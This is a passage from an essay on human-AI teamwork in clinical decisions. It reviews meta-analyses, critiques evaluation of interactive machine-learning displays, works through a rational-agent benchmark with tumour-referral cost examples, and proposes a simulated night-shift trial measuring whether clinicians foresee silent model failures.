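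When people had explanations but no feedback, human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.31. When people had both, pairs did better by 0.30, although the interval included zero and the estimate comes from only 24 results. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them may explain the gap. It is plausible that feedback helps people use explanations, but this is less useful to a doctor whose feedback is late or incomplete.

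Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) recorded whether each experiment included an explanation, and Haag recorded the type of explanation, but neither compared interactive explanations with fixed ones. Their results therefore don't show whether people benefit from being able to change something on the screen.

### What designers claim and what they test

Researchers who build interactive displays for machine learning seldom run experiments that these pooled analyses could include. In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) reviewed 52 papers on displays, including Google's What-If Tool, that were meant to let experts improve a model by adding their knowledge.

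| Evidence in the paper | Papers (of 52) |
|---|---|
| A case study or worked scenario | 52 |
| Users' opinions of the tool | 34 |
| At least one change that somebody actually made to a model or its data | 27 |
| The effect of such a change on the model | 19 |
| How well users performed | 8 |

A case study can show that a display was useful once. To claim that it improves models in general, researchers need to try it on many problems and compare the results with what experts achieve without it. Many papers based the general claim on one to three scenarios. Some used the same few experts to design the tool and to evaluate it, and in three papers the authors were the experts. Many also used well-known datasets, where a designer can build a display to reveal a pattern that is already known.

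Some of the patterns may not have existed, because sixteen papers used a method that reduces data with many variables to a two-dimensional scatter plot. In Stanford HAI's *Shortcomings of Visualizations for Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2023), Hullman warns that such plots show clusters well but can also suggest structure that isn't in the data.

Subramonyam and Hullman object to papers that describe an exploration and then claim a proven benefit, but not to exploratory design work itself, which has to come before any large trial. Their sample ends in 2022, so the proportions may have changed, and it does not cover the whole field. Even the 19 papers that measured an effect mostly reported a model's accuracy or error, and a more accurate model is not evidence that people judged its recommendations better.

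### Comparing people with an ideal user

When people decide badly with a display, its designer needs to know whether they missed the information it showed or drew the wrong conclusion from it. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares how people perform in each experiment with the calculated performance of an ideal user. This user has the same information, knows how often each outcome goes with each display, and always takes the action with the best expected result.

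In a hypothetical group of 100 women with ovarian tumours, a display shows a red shape for the 50 whose risk of cancer is 30% and a blue shape for the 50 whose risk is 2%. A missed cancer again counts as nine times as bad as a needless referral.

| Ideal user | Missed cancers | Needless referrals | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the display, refers everyone | 0 | 84 | 84 |
| With the display, refers only "red" patients | 1 | 35 | 44 |

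The display can therefore save at most 40. Researchers can calculate this figure before recruiting anyone. If it is close to zero, they should choose another task, because even perfect use of the display would hardly help.

Now suppose doctors at two clinics use the display and refer everyone, at a cost of 84. At clinic A, they estimate the risk at 40% for every red patient and 12% for every blue one. At clinic B, they estimate it at 16% for everyone. An ideal user who saw only clinic A's estimates could tell the two groups apart and bring the cost down to 44. Clinic A's doctors have read the display correctly but don't know what blue implies, so someone should tell them that it means a 2% risk. An ideal user couldn't lower the cost using clinic B's estimates, because they are the same for every patient. Clinic B's doctors have missed the difference between the shapes, and a clearer graphic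 might help them.

The benchmark also helps researchers avoid blaming participants unfairly. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Hullman, Kale and Hartline, who argue that many experiments give participants too little information for even an ideal decision-maker to identify the correct response. Low scores in such experiments are therefore weak evidence of human bias.

The benchmark needs known probabilities and agreed values for the outcomes, which are easiest to supply in an invented task. Nobody knows the probabilities for a truly unfamiliar case. The calculation also fixes the available information in advance, so in its simplest form it does not count the benefit of a display that prompts a doctor to order a useful test. A doctor at the bedside may also know things that the display does not show, and could then do better than the benchmark's ideal user.

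### The case for deferring to the model

If the model is right in 80 cases and the doctor and model together are right in 76, the obvious advice is to use the model alone. This argument applies even to a competent doctor if she cannot pick out the model's errors reliably enough, and the ratio she has to beat rises as models improve. The pooled results support the argument for the average decision task in which the AI is stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that, on the outcomes researchers measured, one party alone would have done better than the combinations.

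Better displays might close the gap, since perfect use of both opinions would give 90 right answers in our example. That total depends on the doctor being right in 10 cases where the model is wrong. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that people and machines may make related mistakes because they draw on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. If the model also got all 70 of the doctor's right answers, no display of their two opinions could raise the total above 80.

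A better reply is that conditions change, and the model's 80% accuracy describes patients like those in its test data. Suppose that, on unfamiliar patients, the model's accuracy falls to 50% and the pair's only to 60%. The pair is then four points less accurate than the model on ordinary patients and ten points more accurate on unfamiliar ones, so it is more accurate overall if more than about 29% of patients are unfamiliar. A clinic with that many probably needs a different model. For smaller changes, a clinic would do better to have someone monitor the model's results and suspend it when they deteriorate than to have every doctor second-guess every score. It also can't assume that the pair will be more accurate than the model on unfamiliar patients, since Liu's participants did not beat the model even on unfamiliar cases.

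The case for keeping the doctor is stronger when errors are rare but severe. Vaccaro and colleagues say that people may be worth including if they prevent such errors, even if average accuracy falls somewhat. In the earlier example, catching four missed cancers was worth 12 needless referrals. But researchers still have to show that people do catch these errors. If a model makes one grave error in 1,000 cases, a trial needs about 30,000 cases to include 30 such errors, and the experiments described so far had at most a few dozen cases per person. Researchers can insert grave errors more often, but then, as in the simulator trials, people may be more watchful than they would be at work.

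The argument from accountability doesn't depend entirely on accuracy. Haag writes that responsibility for an AI system's results ultimately rests with people, and a patient harmed by a wrong score needs somebody who can examine the decision and correct it. This is a good reason to have displays that let a doctor investigate a case, but a weaker reason for her to overrule the model whenever she disagrees, since being answerable for a decision doesn't make her better at it. If she has neither the time nor the information to find an error, the clinic has made her take the blame for decisions she doesn't really control.

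Dividing the work may be better than having both parties answer the same question. The tumour model divides it to some extent, because a sonographer judges the scan and the formula combines the measurements. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant. In the 2026 analysis, division of labour was associated with better results for the pair (*p* = 0.031), again without correction for multiple tests. The evidence is weak, but the logic is sound, because each party can do what it does better and nobody has to guess which of two complete answers is wrong.

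### Whether people see a risk coming

Almost all of these measures cover only the time between the advice appearing and the person responding. The common ones in Raees and Papangelis' review are accuracy, agreement, switching, over-reliance and under-reliance. None of them measures whether a user foresaw that a patient would deteriorate or that a model was about to fail. Raees and Papangelis add that few studies follow how reliance develops over time. Bennett's factory and the nuclear simulator came closest to measuring foresight, because participants could act before a shortage or an alarm, but neither included a learned model.

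A trial could measure foresight directly. Nurses and doctors would follow recorded patients through simulated night shifts, one hour at a time. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to work with no model, a risk score alone, a score with a fixed chart, or a score with a display on which they could change inputs and see which measurements were missing or out of date. In two of each participant's 20 shifts, the link to the laboratory would fail without notice. The software would fill in normal results, so the score would stay low while the patient got worse.

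Every hour, participants would estimate the chance that the patient will need intensive care within six hours and the chance that the score is misleading. They could also order a test, at a cost. The main results would be how long before the crisis they recognised the danger and how many false alarms they raised.

The Brier score, where lower is better, penalises both false alarms and missed faults. If faults occur in 10% of shifts, a person who always forecasts a fault with certainty scores 0.90, and a person who always says 10% scores 0.09. Someone who says 60% before half of the faults and 5% the rest of the time scores about 0.055. The researchers could compare participants' forecasts with the model's and with those of an ideal user who saw the same screen. They could also tell half the participants after each shift what had happened, to test whether feedback makes the difference that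 Berger and colleagues suspect.

If 30% of people with the plain score and 50% with the interactive display would recognise a fault in time, the trial would need about 93 faulty shifts per display for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With two faulty shifts per person, that means at least 47 people per display, and probably more, because shifts by the same person are not independent. Records can't show how a patient would have responded to another treatment, so testing whether earlier warnings led to better care would require a separate simulator. The trial would also include only faults that the researchers had thought of. A separate team could choose these after the displays were finished, so that the designers couldn't prepare for them.
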